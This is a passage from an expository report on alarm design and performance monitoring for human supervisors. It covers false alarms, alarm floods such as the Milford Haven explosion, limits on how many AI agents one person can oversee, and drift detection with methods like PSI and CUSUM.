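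Drivers who received understandable warnings rated their trust in the system at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for drivers whose warnings were all true and 2.5 for drivers who received random ones. When threats developed gradually, drivers with understandable warnings braked more often than any other group, while those with random warnings slowed down less and had to swerve more. When a car suddenly pulled out in the final event, the type of warning made no significant difference.

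Lees and Lee therefore advise designers to work harder on eliminating random alarms than understandable ones. They also caution that understandable but unnecessary warnings may become annoying over months of driving, which a half-hour simulator session is too short to test.

Evidence from working controllers is also reassuring. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts, 47% of which were false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond late, and aircraft were no more likely to get too close to each other. Controllers were watching the traffic themselves. They had often acted before the alert sounded, and they could see why it had gone off. A supervisor who looks at an AI agent only when an alarm sounds is in a weaker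 position, more like the students in the chemical plant.

### Raising the threshold

A higher threshold makes each alarm more believable but detects fewer faults. Whether it helps depends on how operators respond, because

faults dealt with = faults detected × share of alarms that operators respond to

Whether the lowest or highest threshold in the table above is better for the original detector depends on how often operators respond to its alarms. If they respond to 40% of alarms at the lowest threshold and 90% at the highest, they deal with 38 faults at the lowest and 52 at the highest. If they respond to 70% at the lowest threshold, they deal with about 67 faults, and the lowest threshold is better. However, it also produces over 5,000 alarms instead of about 160, which may be more than the operators can handle. A team that logs responses can make this comparison with its own figures.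 A designer who looks only at the detector's hit rate will always prefer the lowest threshold.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports two experiments in which student pilots did better with a lower alarm threshold. Twelve pilots in each experiment did a tracking task while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would come too close. Across 80 aircraft, the basic alarm made ten misses and ten false alarms at the higher threshold, compared with four misses and 16 false alarms at the lower one. With the lower threshold, the pilots' sensitivity to conflicts rose from 1.89 to 3.38 and their tracking improved, but false alarms slowed their responses in some conditions.

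Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large gain, given that the two alarms were almost equally sensitive. They also warn against applying the result to rare events. Half the aircraft in the experiments were on a conflicting course, so about 70% of alarms were true even at the lower threshold.

### Requiring a second independent sign

Another option is to sound the alarm only when two detectors agree. If each has a 95% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate, and their errors are independent, both will detect a given fault 90% of the time and both will flag a given normal run 0.25% of the time. The 100,000 runs would then produce 90 true alarms and 250 false ones, so about 27% of alarms would be true. Because the second detector adds evidence, this catches more faults than raising one detector's threshold to reach the same false alarm rate, which would leave only about 69 true alarms.

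This advantage depends on the two detectors giving false alarms independently. If the second detector also gives a false alarm in 40% of the cases where the first one does, there are about 2,000 false alarms and only 4% of alarms are true. Two language models that judge an agent's work from the same misleading log could easily raise the same false alarms. For a refund, a billing record is a better second sign because it comes from a different system.

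Waiting can also provide more evidence. For instance, predictions of whether two aircraft will conflict become more reliable as the aircraft get closer. But waiting uses up time the operator may need, as in Tempe, where Uber's one-second delay left the driver almost no time to respond.

### Graded alarms

A designer can set two thresholds and give strong alarms a different signal from weak ones. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed such displays in 1988 and called them "likelihood alarms". In the worked example, thresholds of 1.64 and 3.09 would produce about 158 strong alarms, 37% of them true, and about 4,930 weak ones, fewer than 1% of them true. A strong alarm could interrupt the supervisor, while a weak one could add the run to a list for later review. If nobody reads that list, the 37 faults on it would go unnoticed.

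Experiments on graded alarms have given mixed results. According to Wickens and Colcombe, Sorkin and colleagues found that these alarms helped people monitor when their other task was difficult. In Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments, adding a middle level for near-conflicts brought no overall benefit and in one of them made the pilots' tracking worse. The middle level covered the cases hardest to judge, and only about half of its alerts were true, so it may have given pilots little help in deciding what to do.

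Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested graded advice on 18 students who searched X-ray images of bags for forbidden items. One version of an automated aid labeled each image "Danger" or "Safe", while the graded version added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. When the aid was right 70% or 80% of the time, the two versions did not differ significantly. At 90%, students had a sensitivity of about 2.8 with the two-label version but 1.87 with the graded version, well below the 2.56 that the aid achieved alone. Perhaps the milder labels encouraged students to overrule advice that was usually right.

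The study had only six students at each level of accuracy, so that result needs to be replicated. Its alarms concerned the contents of bags, so it provides only indirect evidence about alarms that warn of an AI system's own mistakes. For now, graded alarms seem most promising when the grades differ greatly in how often they are correct and each grade calls for a different action.

### Showing the evidence with the alarm

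Operators may not need to trust an alarm if they can check it. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 new students look up the true state of each container. A check took about eight seconds and interrupted the arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, students checked most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. When 70% or 90% of alarms were true, they were right less often (82% and 87% of the time, respectively) because they accepted more alarms without checking.

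A third experiment, with 60 students, lengthened the check to about 14 seconds, and only three students ignored more than 80% of alarms. In a fourth experiment, the benefit depended on how much other work the students had to do.

An alarm about an AI agent can include similar evidence. "Suspicious run" gives the supervisor little information, but "$80 refund reported as complete, no billing record after two hours" identifies the problem and can link to the order. If the alarm is false because the payment service was slow, the supervisor can at least see why it sounded, as could the drivers whose unnecessary warnings had a visible cause.

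Checking still takes time away from other work. In the groups where at most half of the alarms were true, students who could check alarms completed an average of 61 supply orders, against 75 for those who could not. Checking all 5,090 alarms from the first row of the table, at eight seconds each, would take more than 11 hours, or about seven minutes for every real fault found. That time may be well spent if the faults are serious, but a better detector would save most of it.

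## Keeping the number of alarms within what a person can handle

Operators who trust their alarm system can still miss an important alarm if it arrives among hundreds of others. In the last 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994, two operators received 275 alarms, about one every 2.4 seconds.

### The Milford Haven explosion

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated the explosion. A thunderstorm that morning had disturbed several parts of the refinery and started a fire in one of them. The operators shut down every unit except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes a "barrage of alarms" that lasted five hours.

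A valve at the outlet of one column was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept entering the column and could not leave, so the pressure rose and relief valves sent the liquid toward the flare, the stack where a refinery burns off excess gas. The drum meant to catch the liquid on the way overfilled, and liquid surged into a pipe designed for gas, which broke at a corroded bend. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people, none seriously.

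The operators missed the alarm for a high liquid level in that drum. The alarm's priority did little to make it stand out, because 87% of the 2,040 alarms had high priority, including many that only conveyed information. The displays also gave no overview of the process. A screen comparing the flow into the column with the flow out would have shown liquid building up, whatever the valve's indicator showed. HSE recommended adding such comparisons.

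Fewer alarms might not have been enough to prevent the accident. HSE also criticized the decision to keep the unit running and a modification that made it harder to empty the drum. But the operators had five hours to find the blocked column, and for much of that time alarms took up the attention they needed to do so.

### Alarm floods and the industry's targets

An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than an operator can handle. Process plants commonly count a flood as starting when one operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ending when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

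Most plants take their targets from two documents. ISA-18.2 is a standard from the International Society of Automation. EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, first published in 1999 and now in its fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The Institution of Chemical Engineers compiled targets from ISA-18.2 and the guide's third edition in IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021):

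| Measure, per operator | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | about 1, or 2 at most | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |
| Alarms active for more than 24 hours | fewer than 5 (ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | more than 20 |
| Priorities of the alarms that sound | about 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | – |

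The average and peak alarm rates need separate targets because a good average can hide a flood. Hollifield's *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* describes a week that averaged 0.96 alarms per ten minutes, which is on target, but included floods of 118 alarms in 40 minutes and 134 in 30 minutes. If an operator can handle ten alarms in ten minutes, 182 of those alarms probably went unhandled.

The target for long-lasting alarms is meant to keep new alarms noticeable. A standing alarm stays on as long as its condition persists, and operators get used to seeing it. At Three Mile Island, dozens of alarm windows were normally lit, so one more was easy to overlook.

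### Where the targets come from

VanCamp (2016) writes in *Alarm Management By the Numbers* that the figures rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees and need more research. VanCamp markets alarm software at Emerson and is a voting member of the ISA-18.2 committee.

Later research gives the flood threshold some support. Researchers filmed operators dealing with upsets in realistic simulators and estimated that responding to an alarm takes about 49 seconds on average. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) combines this estimate with older advice to keep people busy for at most 80% of the available time. Dividing 49 seconds by 0.8 gives about a minute per alarm, or ten alarms in ten minutes.

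Experiments at Louisiana State University suggest that people can manage more. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, students on a pipeline simulator responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes, but more slowly at 20. Working refinery operators and pipeline controllers then spent an hour each at higher rates. They took about 19 seconds per alarm at 15 alarms per ten minutes and almost 26 seconds at 30, when alarms began to queue. A queue is expected at that rate, since 30 alarms at 26 seconds each require 13 minutes of work every ten minutes.

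The researchers call the published targets conservative, but their participants had no other tasks. A real operator also has to adjust the process, talk to colleagues and fill in records. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (2015) recommends at most one alarm a minute, which matches the flood threshold.

Alarms also differ greatly in how much work they require. Hollifield contrasts an alarm for a stopped pump, where the operator restarts it or starts the spare, with one for a high level in a tank that has three inlets and three outlets. The second could have a dozen or more causes, and an operator might manage only a few like it in an hour. A ceiling of ten alarms in ten minutes is therefore reasonable for simple alarms but far too high for difficult ones. The long-run target of one or two in ten minutes allows time for diagnosis.

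Plants find the target for average alarm rate much easier to meet than the target for peak rate. Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 operator consoles, mostly at North American refineries and petrochemical plants. About a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes. Only two came close to never exceeding ten alarms in ten minutes, and those two may have had no serious upset. Twenty-four had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms. The companies acknowledged that their better consoles were overrepresented, so typical performance was probably worse.

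### Deciding what deserves an alarm

Modern control systems make alarms very easy to add. Hollifield notes that a single temperature sensor may come with a dozen types of alarm, each turned on by ticking a checkbox. Limiting their number therefore starts with a written rule for what counts as an alarm, which the industry calls an alarm philosophy. EEMUA separates alarms from alerts, events and prompts, so that a message can reach the operator or the log without interrupting anyone.

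A team then goes through the alarms one at a time and writes down what the operator should do about each. HSE says every alarm should have a defined response and should sound early enough for the operator to carry it out. If the team can't name an action, the message is not an alarm. Many existing alarms would fail this test. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, cites a 1983 study in which operators acted on only 7% of alarms. Hollifield reports that such reviews usually remove 50% to 75% of a plant's configured alarms, although Hollifield is a consultant who runs these reviews and so has an interest in the result.

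For the online shop whose AI agents issue refunds, part of the list might look like this:

| Message | Supervisor's action | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| An agent retried a tool call once | None | Log only |
| An agent asks to issue a refund above its limit | Approve or refuse | Request in a queue |
| An $80 refund has no billing record after two hours | Check the order and correct it | Low-priority alarm |
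| An agent is paying the same order repeatedly | Stop the agent now | High-priority alarm |

The last two rows differ in priority because priority should depend on how serious the consequence is and how soon the supervisor must act. VanCamp warns against basing it on the worst imaginable chain of failures, since that pushes nearly every alarm toward "critical" and the label no longer helps the supervisor decide what to handle first. The 80/15/5 split is a useful check for this problem, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a quota and relabel a dangerous condition to fit it.

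A display can also group alarms by priority. At 20 alarms per ten minutes, the Louisiana students handled alarms significantly faster with this grouping than with a list in order of arrival. The professionals gained less from grouping, which may be because they had fewer high-priority alarms, but 80% of them preferred it.

### Removing repeats and standing alarms

A few badly configured alarms often cause most alarm activations. In one system that Hollifield describes, ten alarms accounted for 76% of all activations, and two of them went off about 48,000 times in 30 days. Hollifield advises fixing such alarms before reviewing the whole list, because doing so takes little effort and operators notice the relief at once.

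Many alarms are chattering alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly as a reading hovers around the threshold. One fix is a deadband, a gap between the level that starts the alarm and the level that clears it. If a tank's alarm sounds at 90% and clears only below 87%, small ripples around 90% will set it off once instead of dozens of times. Another fix is a delay, so the alarm sounds only after the condition has lasted, say, ten seconds. The delay must be short compared with the time the operator needs to respond.

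Standing alarms take more work because each has its own cause, such as idle equipment, a sensor no longer needed, or a repair waiting for parts. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes the same problem on a cybersecurity display for submarines. The crew can fix some alerts, but others have to wait for a shipyard, and some are built into the installed system and will never clear. Alerts waiting for repair belong on a maintenance list, and those that can never clear need a new rule.

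### Grouping and suppressing alarms

Fixing individual alarms is much less effective against alarm floods, because one event can legitimately set off many alarms. When a pump stops, the system may raise separate alarms for the pump, low flow and low pressure. All three are correct, but the operator needs to know only that the pump stopped. Grouping shows alarms with a common cause as one item that the operator can open to see the rest.

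Suppression goes further and keeps an alarm from sounding at all, often depending on the operating state. A low-flow alarm is useful while a unit is running, but it should be off when the unit is shut down, because no flow is expected then. The control system detects the state and switches to the matching set of alarms. Operators can also shelve an alarm by hand, which silences it temporarily, preferably with a time limit.

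The evidence that suppressing alarms helps operators is weaker than the popularity of the practice suggests. Stanton and colleagues review an experiment by Sanquist and Fujita in which a logic scheme removed 80% of the alarms. Operators using that system took more control actions and needed longer to bring the situation under control. The display also used a new color code, so suppression may not have caused these results. Baker and others found no improvement from logical alarm reduction. Stanton and colleagues suspect that seemingly redundant alarms help operators follow how a disturbance develops, and that operators have to search for this information when the alarms are removed.

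Suppressing alarms both slows the stream and raises the share of important ones, and their own experiment tested these two effects separately. Forty-five people sorted scrolling messages into important alarms and others. They did worse at one message per second than at one every four or eight seconds, but the share of important messages (2%, 6% or 10%) made no significant difference. This favors slowing the stream, though with only five people in each of nine groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the share.

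Suppressing alarms can also hide a fault. Suppose a pump stops and the system silences the low-flow alarm, since low flow is the expected result. The standby pump then starts, but a closed valve blocks its outlet. The flow is now low because of the valve, and the alarm that would reveal this is off. To prevent this, the suppression should have a time limit, so that the alarm sounds if the flow has not recovered two minutes after the standby pump starts.

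An error in detecting the operating state is more dangerous because it can silence a whole set of alarms at once. If a faulty sensor indicates that a running unit has shut down, the display goes quiet and the unit loses its protection. The rule should therefore require at least two independent signs of a shutdown, and the display should show the detected state and the number of suppressed alarms.

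Suppression also improves alarm statistics, but as VanCamp points out, taking a stale alarm off the list this way leaves its cause in place. Anyone who reviews alarm counts should therefore look at the list of suppressed alarms too. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests checking proposed changes against the past month's or year's alarms to see how the system would have performed. Reviewers can use the same check to look for real faults that a new suppression rule would have hidden.

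Conklin and colleagues propose hiding low-value security alerts when a submarine's own data, such as its depth and the number of nearby vessels, indicate that the crew is busy. They recognize that crews could come to accept whatever the system decides, so the design keeps every hidden alert for later audit and regularly requires the operator to review a sample of them. The proposal is untested, but both safeguards would suit any system that handles alerts on a person's behalf.

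### Forty AI agents and one supervisor

Suppose one person supervises 40 AI agents. The monitor checks each agent 30 times an hour, and 2% of checks on a normally working agent give a false alarm. That makes

40 × 30 × 0.02 = 24 false alarms an hour

or four every ten minutes, already double the maximum in the process industry's guidance. At 49 seconds each they would take up about a third of the supervisor's time. If the supervisor needs five minutes to read what the agent did, four alarms mean 20 minutes of work every ten minutes.

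An average of one alarm per ten minutes would require either a false alarm rate of 0.5% or only ten agents. The monitor could also wait for two failed checks in a row. This would add a two-minute delay, but it would reduce false alarms to about one every two hours if successive errors were independent, which they probably would not be.

These false alarms overload the supervisor steadily but seldom cause a flood. If they occur independently at an average of four per ten minutes, more than ten will arrive in only about 0.3% of ten-minute periods. Floods come from shared faults. When the payment service fails, all 40 agents fail their next check, and each agent has a check every two minutes. What the supervisor hears in the first ten minutes depends on the design:

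| Design | Alarms in ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Every failed check sounds an alarm | 200 |
| Each agent's alarm sounds once and stays on until cleared | 40 |
| One alarm for the payment service lists the affected agents | 1 |

Even the middle design would keep the supervisor busy for more than half an hour, at 49 seconds per alarm. Grouping the alarms works here because the agents depend on the same service, so the monitor needs a record of which tools and services each agent uses.

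The group should cover only the alarms that the shared fault explains. A payment outage explains missing billing records, but if one agent starts refunding the wrong orders during the outage, its alarm should still sound. When the service recovers, the monitor should check every agent again. An agent that still has no billing record may have had a separate problem all along.

### How many agents one person can oversee

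Researchers who study people controlling several robots have a simple estimate for this, called fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich introduced the measure in 2003. In its common form,

fan-out = unattended running time / attention time + 1

If an agent works for 20 minutes by itself and then needs five minutes of attention, fan-out is 20/5 + 1 = 5. While the supervisor attends to one agent, the other four are working.

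This assumes that the agents take turns perfectly. If running and attention times instead vary randomly around the same averages (following exponential distributions), a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about six minutes before the supervisor is free to help an agent. On average, only 3.2 of the five agents are working, even though the supervisor is busy only 80% of the time. An agent that has paused only loses working time during the wait, but one that is doing damage can continue for those six minutes.

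The formula also leaves out the time a supervisor needs to remember what an agent was doing. If that adds three minutes to each visit, fan-out drops to 20/8 + 1 = 3.5. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell studied such delays for people controlling several drones. Including the delays lowered the predicted number of drones one person could control by up to 67%, and most of the delay came from operators losing track of the situation.

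A more basic weakness is that poor supervision raises the fan-out estimate. An agent that fails silently appears to run for a long time without help, which increases the estimate. A supervisor who spends ten seconds on each approval instead of five minutes, as people with approval fatigue tend to do, also increases it. The formula is meaningful only if the running time is how long an agent can safely go unwatched and the attention time is long enough to find its mistakes.

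It is not yet well established how many alarms from AI agents a person can handle. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 testing practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They concluded that opaque, changing agents that delegate to each other increase the supervisor's load while leaving less time to intervene. They did not assess whether people can supervise such systems, because that requires experiments with human participants. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) also lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of multi-agent systems.

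Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 industry survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. The alerts were about computer networks and went to whole teams, so these figures cannot be converted into a number of agents per person.

The number of agents may not be the right measure of a supervisor's workload. One agent can start several others, and 20 agents doing routine refunds may need less attention than one rewriting a payment system. The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues showed that people can fail to supervise even a single agent. A team can find its own limit by adding agents gradually and recording how long alarms go unanswered and what share of real faults the supervisor catches. If that share starts to fall, the supervisor has too many agents, even if every alarm still gets a response.

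## Detecting and displaying slow changes in performance

An alarm for a missing billing record catches a fault that appears within hours. Performance can also decline over months, with no single week much worse than the one before. A display has to compare current performance with past performance to reveal this decline, and the result depends heavily on which measures it compares and which earlier period it uses.

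### Three kinds of drift

A system's accuracy depends on which cases it receives, which answers are right, and which answers it gives. If f(x) is the system's answer to input x, then

accuracy = sum over all inputs of P(x) × P(f(x) is right, given x)

where P(x) is how often input x occurs. Each part can change while the others stay the same:

| Kind of drift | What changes | Example for a refund agent | What reveals it |
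|---|---|---|---|
| Input drift | How often each kind of case occurs | More damaged parcels after a holiday | Records of the inputs |
| Concept drift | The right answer to the same case | The shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14 | Newly checked answers |
| System change | The system's answer to the same case | The supplier updates the model | Running old cases again |

The server bugs at Anthropic in 2025 were system changes. One event can cause more than one kind of change. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) warn in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that a routine update to a hospital's record software can alter the definition of a variable. The model then receives different inputs for the same patients and may make wrong predictions.

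### When the right answers come late or never

Charting accuracy requires comparing the system's answers with the correct ones, which often arrive late. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. A company may discover a wrong refund only when a customer complains. In a hospital, a correct warning can lead to treatment that prevents the predicted illness, which makes the warning look like a false alarm.

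Many dashboards therefore plot data that is available immediately, such as the mix of inputs or of the system's predictions. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, cautions that a change in predictions does not by itself prove that performance has worsened. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that input charts cannot detect concept drift if the inputs stay the same. For example, when the shop shortens its return period, customers may keep sending the same requests for a while, so the chart stays flat while the agent approves refunds it should refuse.

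Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, measured how often such charts mislead. They simulated a radio network in which an AI model estimates how a signal is distorted on its way to the base station. They set three monitors to a 5% false-alarm rate in one familiar radio environment, then tested them in ten environments at 13 noise levels. They counted a period as harmful if the model's error was at least 1.5 times its level in the familiar environment, and as harmless if it was at most 1.2 times that level.

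| What the monitor tracked | Alarms in harmful periods | Alarms in harmless periods |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 38% | 31% |
| Activity inside the model | 58% | 34% |
| Estimated error | 82% | 9% |

The input monitor was hardly more likely to sound an alarm when the model was failing than when it was fine. Averaging over five periods improved the error monitor, which then sounded in 96% of failing periods and 8% of harmless ones. But averaging raised the input monitor's alarm rate in harmless periods to 53%, because the additional data made it better at detecting changes that did not affect the model's performance.

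The error monitor worked because radio signals contain short stretches that the receiver already knows. The researchers hid a quarter of these from the model and compared its estimates with them. Most systems have no known signals to compare against, so someone has to check a sample of cases. The error was also an imperfect measure of what users need. When the researchers used this error to switch between the AI model and a conventional method, 33% to 39% of data blocks failed to decode in one test, compared with 16% to 17% for the conventional method alone.

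Input charts can still give an early warning when nobody can measure accuracy yet. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* examined chest X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged and found that performance alone did not reliably show whether the inputs had changed. A team that knows its inputs have changed can check more cases, even if accuracy has not yet fallen.

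### The population stability index

Banks commonly use the population stability index, or PSI, to test whether current borrowers still resemble those in the data behind a credit model. Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the name and the usual limits to a 1994 work by Lewis. The analyst sorts the reference cases into groups, often ten, and compares each group's share then and now:

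PSI = sum over groups of (current share − reference share) × ln(current share / reference share)

No term can be negative, because both factors always have the same sign. Here is an invented example with three groups:

| Refund size | Reference | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50 | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| $50 to $200 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Over $200 | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| PSI | – | 0.06 | 0.24 |

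For March, the first group contributes −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 to the population stability index (PSI), and the third contributes 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041. Under Lewis's limits, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, 0.10 to 0.25 calls for some investigation, and anything higher is a substantial change that may require a new model. By June the share of large refunds has doubled, but the PSI is still just under 0.25.

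The shift does harm only if the agent handles large refunds less accurately than smaller ones. If it gets 96% of the smaller refunds right but only 80% of the large ones, its accuracy has fallen from 92.8% to 89.6%. If it is equally good at both, its accuracy hasn't changed, but the PSI is still 0.24.

The fixed limits also don't account for the number of cases. Even with no real change, random differences between samples produce an average PSI of roughly (g − 1)/n, where g is the number of groups and n is the number of current cases, if the reference sample is much larger. For ten groups, that is 0.18 with 50 cases and 0.009 with 1,000. Potgieter and colleagues point out that moving a single borrower can push a small portfolio past the limits, while in a portfolio of over a million, large numbers of borrowers can shift without exceeding them. Their alternative is based on the chi-square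 statistic, with limits that depend on the sample size and how much change the bank will tolerate.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, shows how badly a fixed limit can behave. Singh drew a random sample of census records on each of 30 simulated days, always from the same data, so that every alarm was false. With a limit of 0.2, the PSI raised these alarms:

| Cases per day | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 or more |
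|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days with a false alarm, of 30 | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

A common alternative, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It gave false alarms on at most 0.4 days out of 30. A test with a 5% false alarm rate should give them on 1.5 days by chance on a single variable, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test may do worse on other data. Another detector, maximum mean discrepancy, also had few false alarms, but it detected almost none of the changes that Singh deliberately introduced. A low false alarm count is therefore not enough reason to choose a detector unless it has also been tested on real or simulated drift.

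### How a moving baseline hides a steady decline

A chart of checked answers can also hide a slow decline if it compares each week with recent weeks. Suppose an agent's success rate has been steady at 95% and then falls by half a point a week, and an alarm sounds if the rate is at least two points below the mean of the previous four weeks. The alarm never sounds, because the rate is never more than 1.25 points below that mean.

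| Week of decline | Success rate | Mean of previous four weeks | Gap to that mean | Gap to a fixed 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 95% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 93% | 94.25% | 1.25 | 2 |
| 10 | 90% | 91.25% | 1.25 | 5 |
| 20 | 85% | 86.25% | 1.25 | 10 |

An alarm that sounds when an agent's success rate drops two points below a moving baseline can miss a slow decline, because the baseline falls as fast as the success rate. For example, an agent could be failing three times as often after 20 weeks without setting off the alarm. With a fixed reference of 95%, the same alarm would sound in week four.

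For a steady decline of s points a week and a baseline of m weeks, the gap settles at

gap = s × (m + 1) / 2

With a four-week baseline and a two-point limit, any decline slower than 0.8 points a week goes unnoticed indefinitely. A seven-week baseline would just catch the half-point decline but would miss anything slower. A moving baseline detects sudden drops well and allows for seasonal changes, so it can be worth keeping as a second alarm, but it can't replace the fixed reference.

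A fixed reference can turn into a moving one if the team resets it after every update. Ten updates that each reduced the success rate by one percentage point would lower it from 95% to 85%, and each new chart would start out looking normal. The original reference should therefore stay on the chart even when the team adds a newer one.

### The cumulative sum chart

A two-point limit is slow to catch a lasting one-point drop. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, handles this better by adding up small shortfalls over time. It comes from factory quality control. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*, a group based mainly at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), tested it on medical AI. To detect a fall, the chart starts at zero and updates after each new result:

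new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + reference − K − new result)

An alarm sounds when the sum exceeds H. K is an allowance for ordinary variation, so only shortfalls larger than K add to the sum. Analysts usually express both settings in standard deviations of the normal results, as K = kσ and H = hσ. K is typically half the drop they want to catch, which makes k = 0.5 for a drop of one standard deviation. A common value for h is 4. A second sum with the signs reversed detects rises.

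Suppose a team checks 1,000 refunds a week and the reference success rate is 95%. Chance gives a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so K is 0.35 and H is 2.8. If the success rate drops to 94% and stays there, the sum grows by about 0.65 a week and passes 2.8 in week five. The two-point limit would take about ten weeks on average to detect the drop, because it triggers only when chance lowers a week's result by at least another point. If nothing changes, either method gives a false alarm roughly once in six years.

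The settings determine how the chart trades delay against false alarms. Prathapan and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a daily performance score fell from 0.86 to 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.05:

| k | h | Average days to detect the drop | Average days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 27 | 404 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 37 | 1,251 |
| 1 | 4 | 184 | 8,197 |
| 1 | 5 | 424 | 62,519 |

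The last two delays are long because the drop was only 0.6 standard deviations. With k = 1, only unusually bad days raise the chart's running total, because a typical day after the drop falls short of k. The rule of setting k to half the drop would give k = 0.3. With that k and h = 12, a standard approximation gives a delay of about 38 days and about 7,500 days between false alarms. False alarms would be nearly as rare as in the third row, and the delay would be about a fifth as long. A team should therefore first decide what size of drop matters, then choose h to suit the number of false alarms it can handle. *AIM-CU*, a free tool based on this work, calculates the settings from an acceptable false alarm rate and estimates the delay.

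In a test on real mammograms, the researchers applied a noise-reducing filter to the images after 60 days, as a clinic might. The share of cancer-free exams that the AI model correctly cleared rose from 83.7% to 87.6%. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, the chart detected the change in about three days on average, with about 285 days between false alarms. The rise may not be an improvement, because the model might also have begun to clear more exams with cancer. The researchers did not track that, because the data contained too few cancers.

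The later study *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) applied the chart to the share of exams that the model classifies as negative, which can be measured without knowing the correct answers. The chart detected a shift of 1.5 standard deviations within five days on average. Because this method tracks only the model's predictions, an alarm is a reason to check cases but does not prove that the model has become less accurate.

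### Controlling false alarms under continuous checking

The more often a team tests for a change in performance, the more likely it is to get a false alarm. If a test has a 5% false alarm rate and the team runs it on fresh data every day, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. CUSUM makes false alarms rare, but one will eventually occur. Some newer methods instead limit the chance of any false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

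Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, designed one for teams that can check only a few answers by hand. A second AI model judges many more cases, and the hand-checked ones correct its bias:

estimated error = AI-judged error on unchecked cases + (true error − AI-judged error) on checked cases

For instance, the AI judge might find errors in 8% of the unchecked cases. In the hand-checked cases, it finds errors in 7%, while people find them in 10%. The estimated error rate is then 8% + (10% − 7%) = 11%. A poor judge makes this estimate less precise but does not bias it, provided the checked cases are a random sample. Checking only the cases that customers complained about would bias the estimate.

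The alarm sounds when

lower bound on average error since monitoring began > upper bound on reference error + tolerance

The lower bound is set loosely enough that, with a chosen probability, it holds at every check. The reference is fixed, so it does not shift with slow changes in performance.

In one experiment, the researchers monitored a small language model that answered questions, using one hand-checked answer and 15 AI-judged answers at each step. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the true average error passed the tolerated level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 for a method that used only the hand-checked answers. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, it came at about step 450. The gains were modest, and the default setting allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which many teams would find too high.

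The method also reacts slowly after a long good period because it averages over the whole history. If error has been 5% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 15%, the average takes 13 weeks to rise by more than two points. The method is therefore better for decisions such as whether to retrain a model than for urgent warnings.

A formal guarantee also holds only when its assumptions do. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that a family of detectors with guaranteed limits on false alarms sounded in all 135 runs on real forecasting data, whatever the threshold. The paper advises counting alarms on data known to be clean before relying on such a guarantee, a sensible check for any of these methods.

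### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies medical records software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

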